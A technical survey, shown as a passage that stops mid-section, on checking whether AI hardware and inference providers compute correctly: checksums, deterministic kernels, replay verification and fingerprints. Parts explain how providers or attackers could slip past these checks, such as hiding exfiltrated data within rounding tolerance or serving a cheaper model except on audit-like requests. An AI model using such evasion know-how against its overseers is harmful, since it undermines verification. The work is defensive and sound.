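In 1984 Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham introduced *algorithm-based fault tolerance* (ABFT), which carries checksums through a calculation along with the data. Suppose a chip multiplies A by B to get C, and let e be a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by e adds up each of its rows, so C·e lists the row sums of C. Since C = A·B,

C·e = (A·B)·e = A·(B·e).

For a matrix product AB, the sums of its rows should equal A multiplied by the vector of row sums of B. The first quantity is computed from the finished product, while the second needs only the inputs. In exact arithmetic, the two differ only if there has been an error or tampering.

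If A has M rows and K columns, and B has K rows and N columns, the full product takes M·K·N multiplications. The check takes about K·N + M·K + M·N operations. When all three dimensions are 4,096, the product takes 69 billion multiplications and the check adds 50 million operations, or 0.07%. This advantage disappears when a model generates text for a single user, because A then has only one row, and adding up the rows of B takes about as many operations as the product itself. In that case, it is better to add up the rows of B, the weight matrix, once and reuse the stored sums. These counts also exclude memory accesses. Huang and colleagues point out that checksums add memory accesses, and memory access is already the main limit on the speed of language models.

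A small example shows how the check works. Writing each matrix row by row, let

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], so C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

The rows of B add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying A by these sums gives 1·11 + 2·15 = 41 and 3·11 + 4·15 = 93, which are the row sums of C. Similarly, the columns of A add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying these sums by B gives 62 and 72, which are the column sums of C.

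Now suppose a fault turns 22 into 26.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Actual sum | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 26 | 45 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 | 93 |
| Actual sum | 62 | 76 | | |
| Expected sum | 62 | 72 | | |

Row 1 and column 2 are both 4 too high. They cross at the wrong entry, and subtracting 4 restores 22.

With two wrong entries, the sums may no longer show where the errors are. If faults add 4 to each of 19 and 50, both row sums and both column sums are 4 too high. Faults that add 4 to each of 22 and 43 would give the same sums.

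The check does not detect some patterns of four errors. For example, adding 1 to 19 and 50 and subtracting 1 from 22 and 43 changes the product to [[20, 21], [42, 51]], but the rows still add up to 41 and 93 and the columns to 62 and 72. Four is the smallest number of errors that can cancel in every row and column, so the check has a Hamming distance of 4, like the memory code that corrects one flip and detects two. Random faults will rarely cancel exactly, but someone tampering with the product could easily choose changes that do.

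### Why a wrong weight passes

The check tests only whether C is the product of A and B, not whether A and B are right. Suppose a bit flip turns the 8 in B into a 9 before the calculation starts. The chip correctly computes [[19, 24], [43, 54]], with row sums 43 and 97. The rows of the altered B add up to 11 and 16, and multiplying A by these sums also gives 43 and 97. The check passes, although two of the four entries in C are wrong for the intended model.

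Stored sums can partly close this gap. If an operator added up the rows of B while B was still correct, the expected row sums would be 41 and 93, and the check would expose the altered weight. It would still miss any change that happened before the operator computed the sums, so a provider who loads a quantized model and then computes its checksums will always pass.

### Rounding and the classical threshold

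Because of rounding, the two routes to a row sum disagree slightly even on sound hardware. The classical threshold for this difference comes from a worst-case bound on rounding errors. Let u be the relative size of one rounding step, which is about 0.00000012 in the 32-bit format and 0.0078 in bf16. A sum of K products involves K such steps, so its relative error can reach about K·u. The rule raises an alarm when, in some row, C·e and A·(B·e) differ by more than

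K·u·‖A‖·‖B‖,

where the bars denote the largest sum of absolute values in any row.

This bound assumes that rounding errors are small enough to add up simply, and its derivation requires K·u to be at most 0.01. For K = 4,096, Ma and colleagues calculate that K·u is about 0.0005 in the 32-bit format, 4 in the 16-bit format float16 and 32 in bf16. Only the 32-bit format meets the condition, so for the other two the theorem gives no limit on how far uncorrupted results may deviate. When Ma and colleagues ran the check in bf16 anyway, it raised false alarms on healthy machines.

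Quantized models that multiply whole numbers avoid the problem, but language model training mostly uses 16-bit floating point.

### Fifteen faulty machines

Ma and colleagues studied silent data corruption on 15 servers that a cloud platform had taken out of production because they returned wrong results. Most other studies flip bits on purpose. Some of the servers had been healthy until customers used them for training. They paired each faulty server with a healthy one and trained the same model on both, using software that fixed the order of every operation. Healthy servers then produced identical results down to the last bit, so any difference came from a fault.

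In one experiment the team compared the two servers' results after every attention and feed-forward step, then overwrote the faulty server's results so that errors couldn't build up. Twelve of the 15 servers returned some wrong values. On the worst server, 2.9% of the values from the attention step were wrong, but on most of the others the share was below 0.002%. The errors came in bursts separated by long stretches of correct work, and some wrong values were more than 100 times the correct value.

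As errors accumulated over 2,500 training steps on the faulty servers, the weights drifted away from those trained on healthy servers, but the training loss stayed nearly identical. Fine-tuning an existing model on the faulty servers mostly gave normal accuracy. On one server, though, the loss jumped near the end of a run, and the finished model got every question wrong. A checksum can't detect this kind of damage when the model is later used, because it only tests whether the multiplication is correct for the weights it is given.

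Ma and colleagues then tested the Huang–Abraham check on every linear layer, using the 32-bit format so that the classical threshold was valid. The check raised frequent alarms on one of the 15 servers and few or none on the other 14. Oddly, that server had been among the least affected in the earlier bf16 comparison.

The team gives three possible reasons for this poor result. The errors may have been too small, relative to the whole matrix, to exceed the threshold. The checksums' extra computation may have changed the load on the chips enough to make the faults rarer, which is plausible because one server's errors were rare when the team compared results often and appeared at every step when it compared them less often. Or the faults may lie outside matrix multiplication. Only in the first case would the check have missed errors it is meant to detect. Khosla's summary of the experiment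 mentions only that case, which makes the result look like clearer evidence against checksums than it is. The result still counts against using checksums to find faulty servers, and Ma and colleagues conclude that recomputing results may be more dependable.

### A threshold from measurement

Khosla's independent, single-author study from October 2026 provides the bf16 threshold, which can't be derived from theory. Khosla multiplied 20,000 pairs of random 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on one NVIDIA T4 GPU. For every row, Khosla recorded the difference between the two versions of the row sum, divided by what the sum would have been if all the numbers were positive. This gave about 80 million differences from sound hardware.

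The goal was at most one false alarm per million multiplications. Since each multiplication has 4,096 rows, a single row may raise a false alarm only about once in 4 billion times, which is too rare to observe directly. Khosla therefore fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest 1% of the differences and extrapolated to get a threshold of 3.14 millionths. In a model with 224 matrix products per token (seven in each of 32 layers), this target would allow one false alarm every 18 million tokens.

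The true false-alarm rate may be higher than one per million multiplications. In a pilot run of 2,000 uncorrupted multiplications, the largest difference was 3.25 millionths, just over the threshold. At a rate of one per million, only about one such pilot in 500 would contain a false alarm. Finding one in so small a sample is a reason for caution, though Khosla is reassured that the threshold lies between the largest values seen in two clean runs.

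Khosla measured the detection rate by flipping bits in the computed matrix product. A bf16 number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its scale, and seven mantissa bits that set its digits.

| Bits flipped | Caught with one flip | Caught with four flips |
|---|---|---|
| Upper exponent bits | 166 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Lower exponent bits | 138 of 200 | 196 of 200 |
| Sign bit | 156 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
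| Upper mantissa bits | 10 of 200 | 24 of 200 |
| Lowest three mantissa bits | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

The check caught 304 of 400 single exponent flips, or 76%. Khosla had set 90% as the passing mark before writing any code, so the check failed. It also caught none of the 600 samples with one, two or four flips in the lowest mantissa bits.

The check's threshold explains most of these figures. It corresponds to an error of about 13 in a row's sum, while entries in the product of Khosla's random matrices are typically about 21 in size. Flipping a sign changes an entry by twice its size, so the check misses the flip if the entry is smaller than about 6.6. About 24% of entries are that small, which is close to the 22% of sign flips the check missed. An exponent flip either makes an entry vastly larger, which is easy to detect, or shrinks it, which changes the row's sum by no more than the entry's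 original size. The check therefore misses shrunken entries that were originally smaller than about 13. Flips in the lowest mantissa bits change an entry by at most about 3%, which is far too little to detect.

Much of the noise seems to come from rounding each entry to bf16 when the GPU stores it. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* gives the same reason why checksums on stored bf16 results work poorly. The noise grows with the number of entries in each sum. In an earlier version of the experiment, Khosla combined all the rows into a single total for the matrix, and the check missed every sign flip. Splitting each row into shorter pieces should therefore make smaller errors detectable, but it requires more checksums.

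The detection rate for sign flips stayed between 73% and 81% across a 16-fold range of K, with no trend, because the entries and the rounding noise grow together. Khosla had also expected errors to become harder to detect as K grew, since each entry then sums more products.

A flipped exponent bit can turn a number into infinity or NaN ("not a number"). Checking whether NaN exceeds a threshold always returns false, so code that relies only on this check misses the most extreme failures. Khosla's analysis initially made this mistake and understated some detection rates by as much as 14 percentage points.

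The results cover one type of GPU and one kind of random matrix, and the threshold won't carry over to other hardware. Real faults also occur during the multiplication, whereas Khosla flipped bits only after it had finished. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports on simulations of faults in the logic gates of a production-class GPU, which took over three million hours of simulator time. Only a minority of the resulting bit-flip patterns were single-bit flips. In Khosla's data, several exponent flips at once were much easier to catch than one, so the 76% could be too pessimistic for some real faults, and it doesn't measure how often such faults occur.

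### Ignoring harmless errors

Missing a small error matters less if the error doesn't change the answer, and some designs use this fact. *ReaLM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit for AI chips that deliberately lets some errors pass to save energy. A chip uses less power at a lower voltage but makes more arithmetic mistakes, and redoing every affected multiplication would cancel much of the savings.

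The team first flipped bits in simulated multiplications to learn which errors matter. Most types of layer tolerated a few large errors or many small ones, but a moderate number of medium-sized errors did the most damage. The layers that end the attention and feed-forward steps were fragile. Both feed into normalization, which rescales a whole list of values by statistics such as their spread, so one huge wrong value distorts all the others.

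The circuit compares checksums and adds up the differences. It uses the total to calculate how large a single difference must be to count as significant, and triggers a recomputation only if there are too many significant differences. Xie and colleagues tuned these limits to allow a small loss of quality, either a rise of 0.3 in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, or a fall of 0.5% in accuracy.

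An output that passes this check may well be corrupted. "Harmless" here refers to average benchmark scores, and an error that doesn't change the average can still change one user's answer. The circuit works on whole numbers, and the design assumes that the memory delivers correct data. The design also doesn't cover much of the work of generating text for a single user, because chips usually do the one-row multiplications this involves in a separate unit.

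Huang and colleagues instead reduce the work by checking only some layers. In their fault injections, layers that lengthen a list of numbers tended to dampen errors, while layers that shorten it amplified them. They therefore put checksums only on layers that shorten the list or keep its length. In the models they studied, these include the same two layers that Xie and colleagues found fragile. Huang's team attributes the fragility to the change in length, and Xie's team attributes it to the normalization that follows. These results don't show which explanation is right, because both apply to the same layers.

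### Checking the whole attention step

A checksum on a single multiplication can't be carried through attention, the step in which a model combines information from different tokens. The model multiplies a *query* for the current token by a *key* for each token in view to get a score for each. A non-linear function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the tokens' *value* vectors.

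*Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) describes Flash-ABFT, a single check that covers the attention step. The circuit attaches to each value vector the sum of its entries, then averages these sums with the same weights it uses to average the vectors. For value vectors (1, 3) and (5, 7) with weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the output is (4, 6), whose entries add up to 10. The sums of the two vectors are 4 and 12, and their weighted average is also 10.

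However, the output and the checksum use the same weights, so a fault in the weights can go undetected. If a fault makes both weights 0.5, the output becomes (3, 5), which adds up to 8, and the checksum is the average of 4 and 12, which is also 8. A damaged query should also go undetected, since it changes the weights on both sides of the comparison.

That makes the team's results somewhat puzzling. They flipped single bits at random in the circuit's storage, which includes the queries, and report that the check caught 97% to 99% of the faults. They don't break this figure down by location. Most of the remaining faults hit the checker itself and caused an alarm about a correct output, which the paper counts as a false positive. The paper doesn't report how often the check raises an alarm when there is no fault. With bf16 arithmetic and an alarm threshold of one millionth, that rate could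 be substantial. Between 0.3% and 0.5% of faults went unnoticed, partly because the result was NaN, which an explicit test would catch.

*FT-Transformer* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) protects the attention step in software on ordinary GPUs, and can repair errors as well as detect them. For each column, it keeps the plain sum and a weighted sum that multiplies the first entry by 1, the second by 2, and so on. In the earlier example, column 2 holds 22 and 50, so its plain sum is 72 and its weighted sum is 1·22 + 2·50 = 122. If 50 becomes 54, the plain sum rises by 4 and the weighted sum by 8. Dividing 8 by 4 gives 2, so the entry in row 2 is wrong, and it is 4 too high. If 22 becomes 26, both sums rise by 4, so the error is in row 1. The method assumes one error per column.

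For parts of the softmax where these checksums don't apply, the software restricts results to a plausible range. Earlier methods ran each part of attention as a separate GPU program with its own check and stored every score in between, which is slow for long texts because the number of scores grows with the square of the length. Dai and colleagues run all of attention and its checks in one program, and arrange the checksums so that each GPU thread adds only numbers it already holds.

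| Design | What it checks | Reported benefit | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Whole-number products, ignoring harmless errors | For one type of layer at low voltage, perplexity rose by 0.29 instead of 18.54 | 1.42% of chip area, 1.79% of power |
| Huang and colleagues | Only layers that shorten the list of numbers or keep its length | Avoided 80–90% of the accuracy lost to faults | 31–32% of the work of checking every layer (estimated from operation counts) |
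| Titopoulos and colleagues | Attention, on a special-purpose chip | Caught 97–99% of injected faults | 4.55% of chip area, 1.53% of power on average |
| Dai and colleagues | Attention, on ordinary GPUs, with repair | 3.7 to 7.6 times faster than checking each operation separately | 13.9% on average |

The percentages in the table don't measure the same thing. A check can prevent 90% of the accuracy loss while missing most faults, if those faults do little harm. The evidence for all four designs comes from injected faults, and their developers haven't shown how well they would work on machines like the 15 that Ma and colleagues tested.

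Checksums are also hard to deploy. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* points out that the multiplications that dominate training run inside chip makers' closed software libraries, which outsiders can't modify. An operator can still read the finished product from memory and check it, as Khosla did, but by then the GPU has rounded it to bf16. In production, operators mostly look for malfunctioning servers, take them out of service and restart training from an earlier saved state. This limits the damage but doesn't identify which multiplication was wrong.

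## Repeating the computation and comparing results

Running the whole calculation again checks every step, including the sampler and the code that connects the layers, whereas checksums cover one type of operation at a time. In *duplicate execution*, two machines receive the same input and a program compares their answers. This doubles the amount of computation. As with two copies of a bit, a disagreement doesn't show which machine was wrong, and the comparison misses a bug common to both runs.

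Rerunning a computation on the same chip will usually expose a transient fault, because such a fault rarely affects the same calculation twice. But a chip with a manufacturing defect may repeat its error, so the rerun should use a different chip.

Exact comparison works only if two correct runs always produce identical outputs. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that settles disputes about an answer through independent reruns, and notes that even a one-bit difference between honest runs would look like dishonesty. Ordinary language model servers are far less consistent than this method requires.

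### Why sound runs disagree

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

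Text generation usually involves no *atomic* additions, which are additions whose order depends on which GPU core finishes first, and a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication gets the same bits every time. Thinking Machines therefore argues that the unpredictable order in which cores finish, a popular explanation for why repeated runs give different results, is rarely the cause.

The *batch*, the group of requests that the server processes together, changes between runs. The small GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called *kernels*, divide up the work differently for different batch sizes. With many requests, each core can compute a whole sum. With few requests, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and combine the partial results.

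Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4. A single core working from left to right gets 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 at every step. If two cores share the work, one gets 100 + 0.4 = 100 and the other gets 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Their total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. The way the work is split can depend on how busy the server is, which the user can't see, so the difference looks random.

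Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested whether inference is repeatable on rented NVIDIA GPUs with unmodified software. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when the GPU type, software versions, quantization method, number of GPUs sharing each layer and batch size were the same. The text of the other requests in the batch never affected whether runs matched. The only source of true randomness was a kernel that used atomic additions, which ran for some integer-quantized models.

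Different physical cards of the same type also gave identical results. Ma and colleagues relied on the same kind of repeatability when they paired faulty servers with healthy ones. In practice, it can be hard to control all the conditions. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that 16 of 20 repeated runs of a fixed model on a fixed input matched the original token for token.

### Fixing the order of additions

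An operator can remove the effect of the batch with *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order however many requests arrive. Thinking Machines wrote such kernels for normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations that add up long lists of numbers. The matrix multiplication kernel always divides the work in the same way. Ordinary attention kernels split the entries into however many pieces will keep the GPU busy. The new attention kernel fixes the size of each piece instead, so 1,000 entries always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

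With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after improvements to attention. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the serving program SGLang adopted the approach. Cankaya cites a technical report in which the Chinese company DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for its own batch-invariant kernels, so the slowdown may be shrinking.

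*LLM-42* (2026) describes a server that generates tokens with fast, ordinary kernels, then replays them in a batch of fixed shape so the additions always happen in the same order. If a replayed token differs, the server discards the mismatched text and continues from the replayed version. This is meant to make outputs repeatable, but a transient hardware fault that changed a token in the fast run should also cause a mismatch.

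Even with batch-invariant kernels, different types of GPU can produce different results. NVIDIA's *tensor cores*, the units that multiply matrices, round intermediate results in undocumented ways that change between chip generations. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes an operation that returns 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) avoids tensor cores for this reason. Its kernels use only a basic multiply-and-add instruction whose result an international standard defines to the last bit, and the shape of the matrices alone determines the order of additions. In seven test multiplications, three types of GPU gave identical results. An earlier method, which used 32-bit arithmetic but let NVIDIA's library choose the order of additions, never gave identical results on all three GPUs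 in the same tests, though its errors were so small that the chosen tokens usually agreed. The new kernels cover only the linear layers, so attention and normalization could still differ between chips.

Cankaya imitates the rounding in the provider's software without changing that software. The emulator runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces how several NVIDIA GPUs align, cut off and combine numbers, including their approximations for exponentials and square roots. In one test, it reproduced a full pass through a model with 4 billion parameters. The provider has to report its hardware and software and record the batch size for every pass. The check then gives a pass or fail result without needing a threshold. Rounding errors become useful evidence because they depend on the hardware and software that produced them. Emulation is slow, though. According to Cooper and colleagues, the similar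 emulator in *Hawkeye* is about ten times slower.

### Replaying a finished answer

Most providers offer neither fixed kernels nor records of their batch sizes, so a practical check has to tolerate rounding differences. Comparing two separately generated answers doesn't work well, because once one run writes "Queens" and the other writes "New York City", the rest of the text can differ even though both runs were sound.

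*Replay* avoids this problem. The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's finished answer through a trusted copy of the model. At each position, the copy's input is the prompt and the provider's tokens up to that point, so a near-tie at one token doesn't change the input at later positions. Replay is also faster than generation because the model can process all the tokens at once, as it does with a prompt. Karvonen and colleagues put its throughput at three to five times that of generation.

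At temperature 0, the verifier checks whether each token had the highest logit, or nearly the highest. At higher temperatures the sampler draws tokens at random, so an unlikely token may be perfectly honest. Karvonen and colleagues deal with this in a method called Token-DiFR, which fixes the random numbers in advance:

1. The provider and the verifier use the same random *seed*, a starting value from which a program generates a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers.
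2. For every token in the vocabulary, the provider's sampler takes a noise value g from this sequence, multiplies it by the temperature T and adds it to the token's logit ℓ. It picks the token with the highest total. If the noise follows a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, this is equivalent to drawing tokens with their usual probabilities. The serving program vLLM already samples this way.
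3. The verifier replays the text, computes its own logits, adds the same noise and finds the token that it would have picked.
4. The score for that position is the verifier's total for its own token v minus its total for the provider's token p:

   δ = (ℓᵥ + T·gᵥ) − (ℓₚ + T·gₚ).

If the tokens match, δ is 0. If the verifier's top-k or top-p setting would have excluded the provider's token, the score is infinite. The method caps large scores so that a few of them can't dominate the result. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs.

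An invented example with three possible tokens and a temperature of 1 shows how the score separates rounding from a wrong model.

| Token | Shared noise | Verifier's logit | Verifier's total | Honest provider's total | Quantized provider's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.30 | 2.04 | 2.34 | 2.30 | 1.90 |
| blue | 0.45 | 1.88 | 2.33 | 2.35 | 2.20 |
| green | 1.20 | 0.51 | 1.71 | 1.70 | 2.40 |

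The verifier would pick "red". The honest provider's logits differ slightly because of rounding, so it picks "blue", for a score of 2.34 − 2.33 = 0.01. The quantized model picks "green", for a score of 2.34 − 1.71 = 0.63. Without the shared noise, the verifier would have little reason to object to "green", since its own logits give that token a probability of about 10%. With the shared noise, the trusted model would have picked "green" only if its logits had been off by 0.63, far more than the rounding differences in this example.

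A single token is rarely enough to show whether a provider used the correct setup, because many tokens are so predictable that a wrong setup also produces them. For Llama 3.1 8B, honest runs matched the verifier's token 99% of the time, runs with 4-bit weights matched it 92% of the time, and runs with the wrong seed still matched it 76% of the time.

### What Token-DiFR detects

For the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, Token-DiFR distinguished runs with 4-bit weights from honest runs with an AUC of 0.9993 across all possible thresholds after 300 tokens (a few paragraphs of text). When Karvonen and colleagues allowed at most 1% false positives, the AUC was 0.977 after 300 tokens and reached 1.000 after 1,000. An 8-bit key-value cache was harder to detect. Under the same limit, the AUC was 0.93 after 3,000 tokens and 1.000 after 10,000.

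In this test, the honest runs used several hardware setups. Mixing GPU types made almost no difference for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, but a large difference for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The verifier in the table below always ran vLLM on an H200 GPU.

| Provider's setup (Qwen3-30B-A3B) | Tokens matching the verifier's | Average score, excluding ruled-out tokens | Tokens ruled out by top-k or top-p |
|---|---|---|---|
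| Honest, same GPU type and software | 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.01% |
| Honest, A100 GPU | 97% | 0.02 | 0.11% |
| Honest, different software (HuggingFace) | 95% | 0.06 | 0.24% |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 99% | 0.00 | 0.40% |
| 8-bit key-value cache | 96% | 0.02 | 0.40% |
| 4-bit weights | 93% | 0.05 | 1.14% |
| Wrong seed | 85% | 0.27 | 0.01% |

The honest run with different software has a worse average score than the run with 4-bit weights. The 4-bit model is detectable mostly because it produces tokens that the verifier would have ruled out, so the cap on large scores is important. In some experiments, a well-chosen cap reduced the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five.

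The temperature error scores lower on average than honest output from an A100. With mixed GPUs, the standard detector's AUC was only 0.77 after 10,000 tokens, and when false positives were limited to 1%, it did no better than chance. When the verifier and the provider used the same GPU type and software, a few thousand tokens were enough for detection.

Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a sampler bug. For 1% of tokens, the sampler ignored the logits and picked at random from the k most probable tokens, with k set to 2 or 32. Token-DiFR detected both versions in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3-30B-A3B with mixed GPUs, averaging the scores did not reveal the version with k = 2, because many small rounding differences masked the few bad tokens. The team then set every score to zero except roughly the highest 1 in 10,000 before averaging, which raised the AUC to 1.0 at 10,000 tokens. This rule suits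 rare, large errors but would be a poor way to find small, constant ones, so the team recommends running several detectors side by side.

In November 2025, the team sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B, at temperature 0 so that no seed was necessary. Groq's answers were close to those of the full 16-bit model. SiliconFlow's resembled those of an 8-bit version, which is what the company advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older conversation template with older instructions to the model, which probably explains much of their difference. A high score shows that a provider did something the verifier didn't expect, not necessarily that it served a worse model.

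A dishonest provider can also evade audits run at temperature 0 by using the proper model for temperature-0 requests, which look like audits, and a cheaper model for all others. Preventing this requires providers to let customers set the seed on ordinary requests.

### Tampering within the rounding

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) uses the same scores to detect an attacker who controls a model server and smuggles out stolen data in ordinary answers by influencing which tokens appear. The replay runs on a separate, isolated server that doesn't need to be fast, so its operator can choose simpler and more trustworthy hardware and software. The same comparison would also reveal accidental bugs.

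Another common sampler lays the token probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws one random number in that range and picks the token whose segment contains it. If the verifier and provider share a seed, the verifier knows the number and can measure how close it is to the segment of the token the provider returned.

Any tolerance for rounding gives an attacker some freedom. In the example with three colours, the attacker could choose "red" or "blue", and either choice would look like rounding. Cankaya objects to statistical checks because they can limit how much an attacker hides but can't reduce it to zero. Exact recomputation can remove this freedom, but only if the provider records everything that affects the rounding. The freedom hardly matters when the goal is to find a quantized model or a broken sampler, but it matters more when an attacker needs to hide only a few bits.

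### Fingerprints of internal values

Quite different sets of logits can produce the same token, so a token is weak evidence of the calculation behind it. The provider can give better evidence by sending a *fingerprint*, a short summary of the model's internal values, along with the text. The verifier runs the same text through the model, computes its own fingerprint and measures the difference between the two.

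*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) makes a fingerprint from the list of numbers that leaves the model's last layer, which has 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B. It keeps only the 128 largest, because rounding affects large values less than small ones. It then finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, each a position and its value, and stores the coefficients. This takes 258 bytes, including a number needed for decoding, while storing the positions and values directly would take 768. Storing one fingerprint for every 32 tokens takes about 8 bytes per token.

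The verifier then counts how many of the 128 values differ in scale and rejects the answer if more than 38 do. It also limits how much the smaller digits can differ. In tests with different GPUs and attention programs, honest runs had at most 28 mismatches in scale. Adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos in every response produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125.

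Ong and colleagues report no false positives or missed cases, but they chose the limits after looking at these same error statistics. The gap between 28 and 67 is wide enough that this probably doesn't matter for large changes, but it does matter for smaller ones. They found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, and they expect slight changes to a prompt or to a model's training to be much harder to detect. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's fixed limits failed to detect quantization, although a detector trained on the same fingerprints could.

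Karvonen and colleagues' own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, reduces the internal values to a few numbers by multiplying them by a random matrix that both sides generate from a shared seed. This roughly preserves distances, so sets of values that are far apart usually have fingerprints that are also far apart. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights from two tokens with an AUC of 0.9997, or 0.985 when the AUC was restricted to false positive rates of at most 1%. Token-DiFR needed hundreds of tokens for a similar result. In the hardest setting, with different GPUs on each side, detecting an 8-bit cache took 7.25 bytes per token, compared with 32 for TOPLOC.

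Fingerprints don't show whether the provider sampled tokens correctly. Under the same 1% limit, Activation-DiFR did no better than chance at detecting a wrong seed or temperature, however many tokens the team used. A provider can therefore pass the fingerprint check with text that the model did not generate.

Such cheating may save money, although Karvonen and colleagues argue that it wouldn't because the provider would still have to run the right model to get the fingerprint. Ong and colleagues point out that a provider could write the answer with a cheap model and then run the expensive one over the finished text. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that running a model over finished text has three to five times the throughput of generation. If the cheap model costs half as much to run, the total would be about 70–83% of the cost of generating the answer with the expensive model, before counting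 the memory needed to hold both models.

Token-DiFR would make this cheating hard to hide, because the cheap model would often pick tokens that the right model would not pick given the same noise. Using both methods checks both the calculation and the sampling. Neither team has tested *speculative decoding*, the honest version of this arrangement, in which a small model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. Karvonen and colleagues sketch a check for it, but the provider would have to record how it arrived at each token.

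### How many outputs to check

A verifier doesn't have to replay everything. If it picks each output for replay with probability q, and k outputs have been altered, the chance that it misses all of them is (1 − q)^k. The chance of checking at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^k.

| Altered outputs | Checking 0.1% | Checking 1% | Checking 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 65% |
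| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Checking a small sample of outputs soon catches systematic faults. If a routing error affects 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's did at first, it alters 8,000 outputs in a million. Checking one output in 1,000 would have a 99.97% chance of including at least one of them. If replay costs between a fifth and a third as much as generation, checking 1% of outputs adds only about 0.2% to 0.3% to the computing bill.

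Random checks deter people who need to cheat often, but they do little to stop someone who needs to alter only one output. If the verifier checks 1% of outputs, a single changed bank transfer or medical answer has a 99% chance of going undetected. Catching it with 95% probability would require checking 95% of all outputs.

The formula also assumes that replay always recognizes an altered output. If replay recognizes one only with probability D, the chance falls to 1 − (1 − qD)^k. D may be well below 1 when the change affects only a word or two, because averaging over hundreds of tokens hides it. Checking for single suspicious tokens instead causes false alarms. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B under the verifier's settings, rounding caused about 0.04% of the provider's tokens to be ruled out. If these are spread evenly, roughly one honest 500-token answer in six contains such a token. A verifier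 could reduce these alarms by measuring how far outside the limit each token fell.

The selection must also be unpredictable. A provider that knows which outputs the verifier will check can compute only those correctly, so the verifier should choose them after the provider has delivered its answers.

### What the verifier needs

Replay requires the model's weights. Anyone can download an open model's weights, but for closed models such as Claude, only the company or somebody it trusts with the weights can run the check. Token-DiFR also requires the exact sampling procedure and, unless the temperature is 0, the seed. The sampling code is usually only a few dozen lines, so providers could agree on a common version without much effort.

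The verifier must also know the full input, including anything the provider adds to the user's text. Cooper and colleagues ran into this problem by accident because the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt. Tests that ran past midnight therefore compared answers to different inputs. As a result, up to 37.6% of the prompts gave different answers on different GPUs, which looked like a hardware effect until the team set a fixed date.

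Finally, the verifier needs a threshold and a correct reference. Setting the threshold by collecting honest runs from every acceptable setup is laborious, so Karvonen and colleagues suggest a shortcut. The verifier makes a small change that the user would tolerate, such as storing the key-value cache in 8 bits, measures how much it raises the score, and flags anything that scores higher. This gives a clear threshold but doesn't test the reference. If the reference has a bug, a provider with the same bug will pass and a provider without it may fail.

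## Testing many outputs against a reference distribution

Replay needs the model's weights, which users of closed models don't have. These users can still test whether an endpoint (an address that serves a particular model) answers like a trusted deployment, using only text from an API. At temperatures above 0, even a sound model gives different answers to the same prompt, so the test compares *distributions*, or how often each answer appears. The result applies to the endpoint as a whole and doesn't show which answers were bad.

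### Comparing two sets of answers

Suppose a user asks two endpoints for a random number between 1 and 100, ten times each. The trusted endpoint returns "42" seven times and "37" three times, while the suspect one returns "42" twice and "37" eight times.

To measure the difference, the user counts matching pairs. Among the trusted answers, 24 of the 45 possible pairs match, and among the suspect answers, 29 of 45 do. Of the 100 pairs with one answer from each endpoint, 38 match. The distance is the share of matches within each set minus twice the share between them:

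24/45 + 29/45 − 2 × 38/100 = 0.42.

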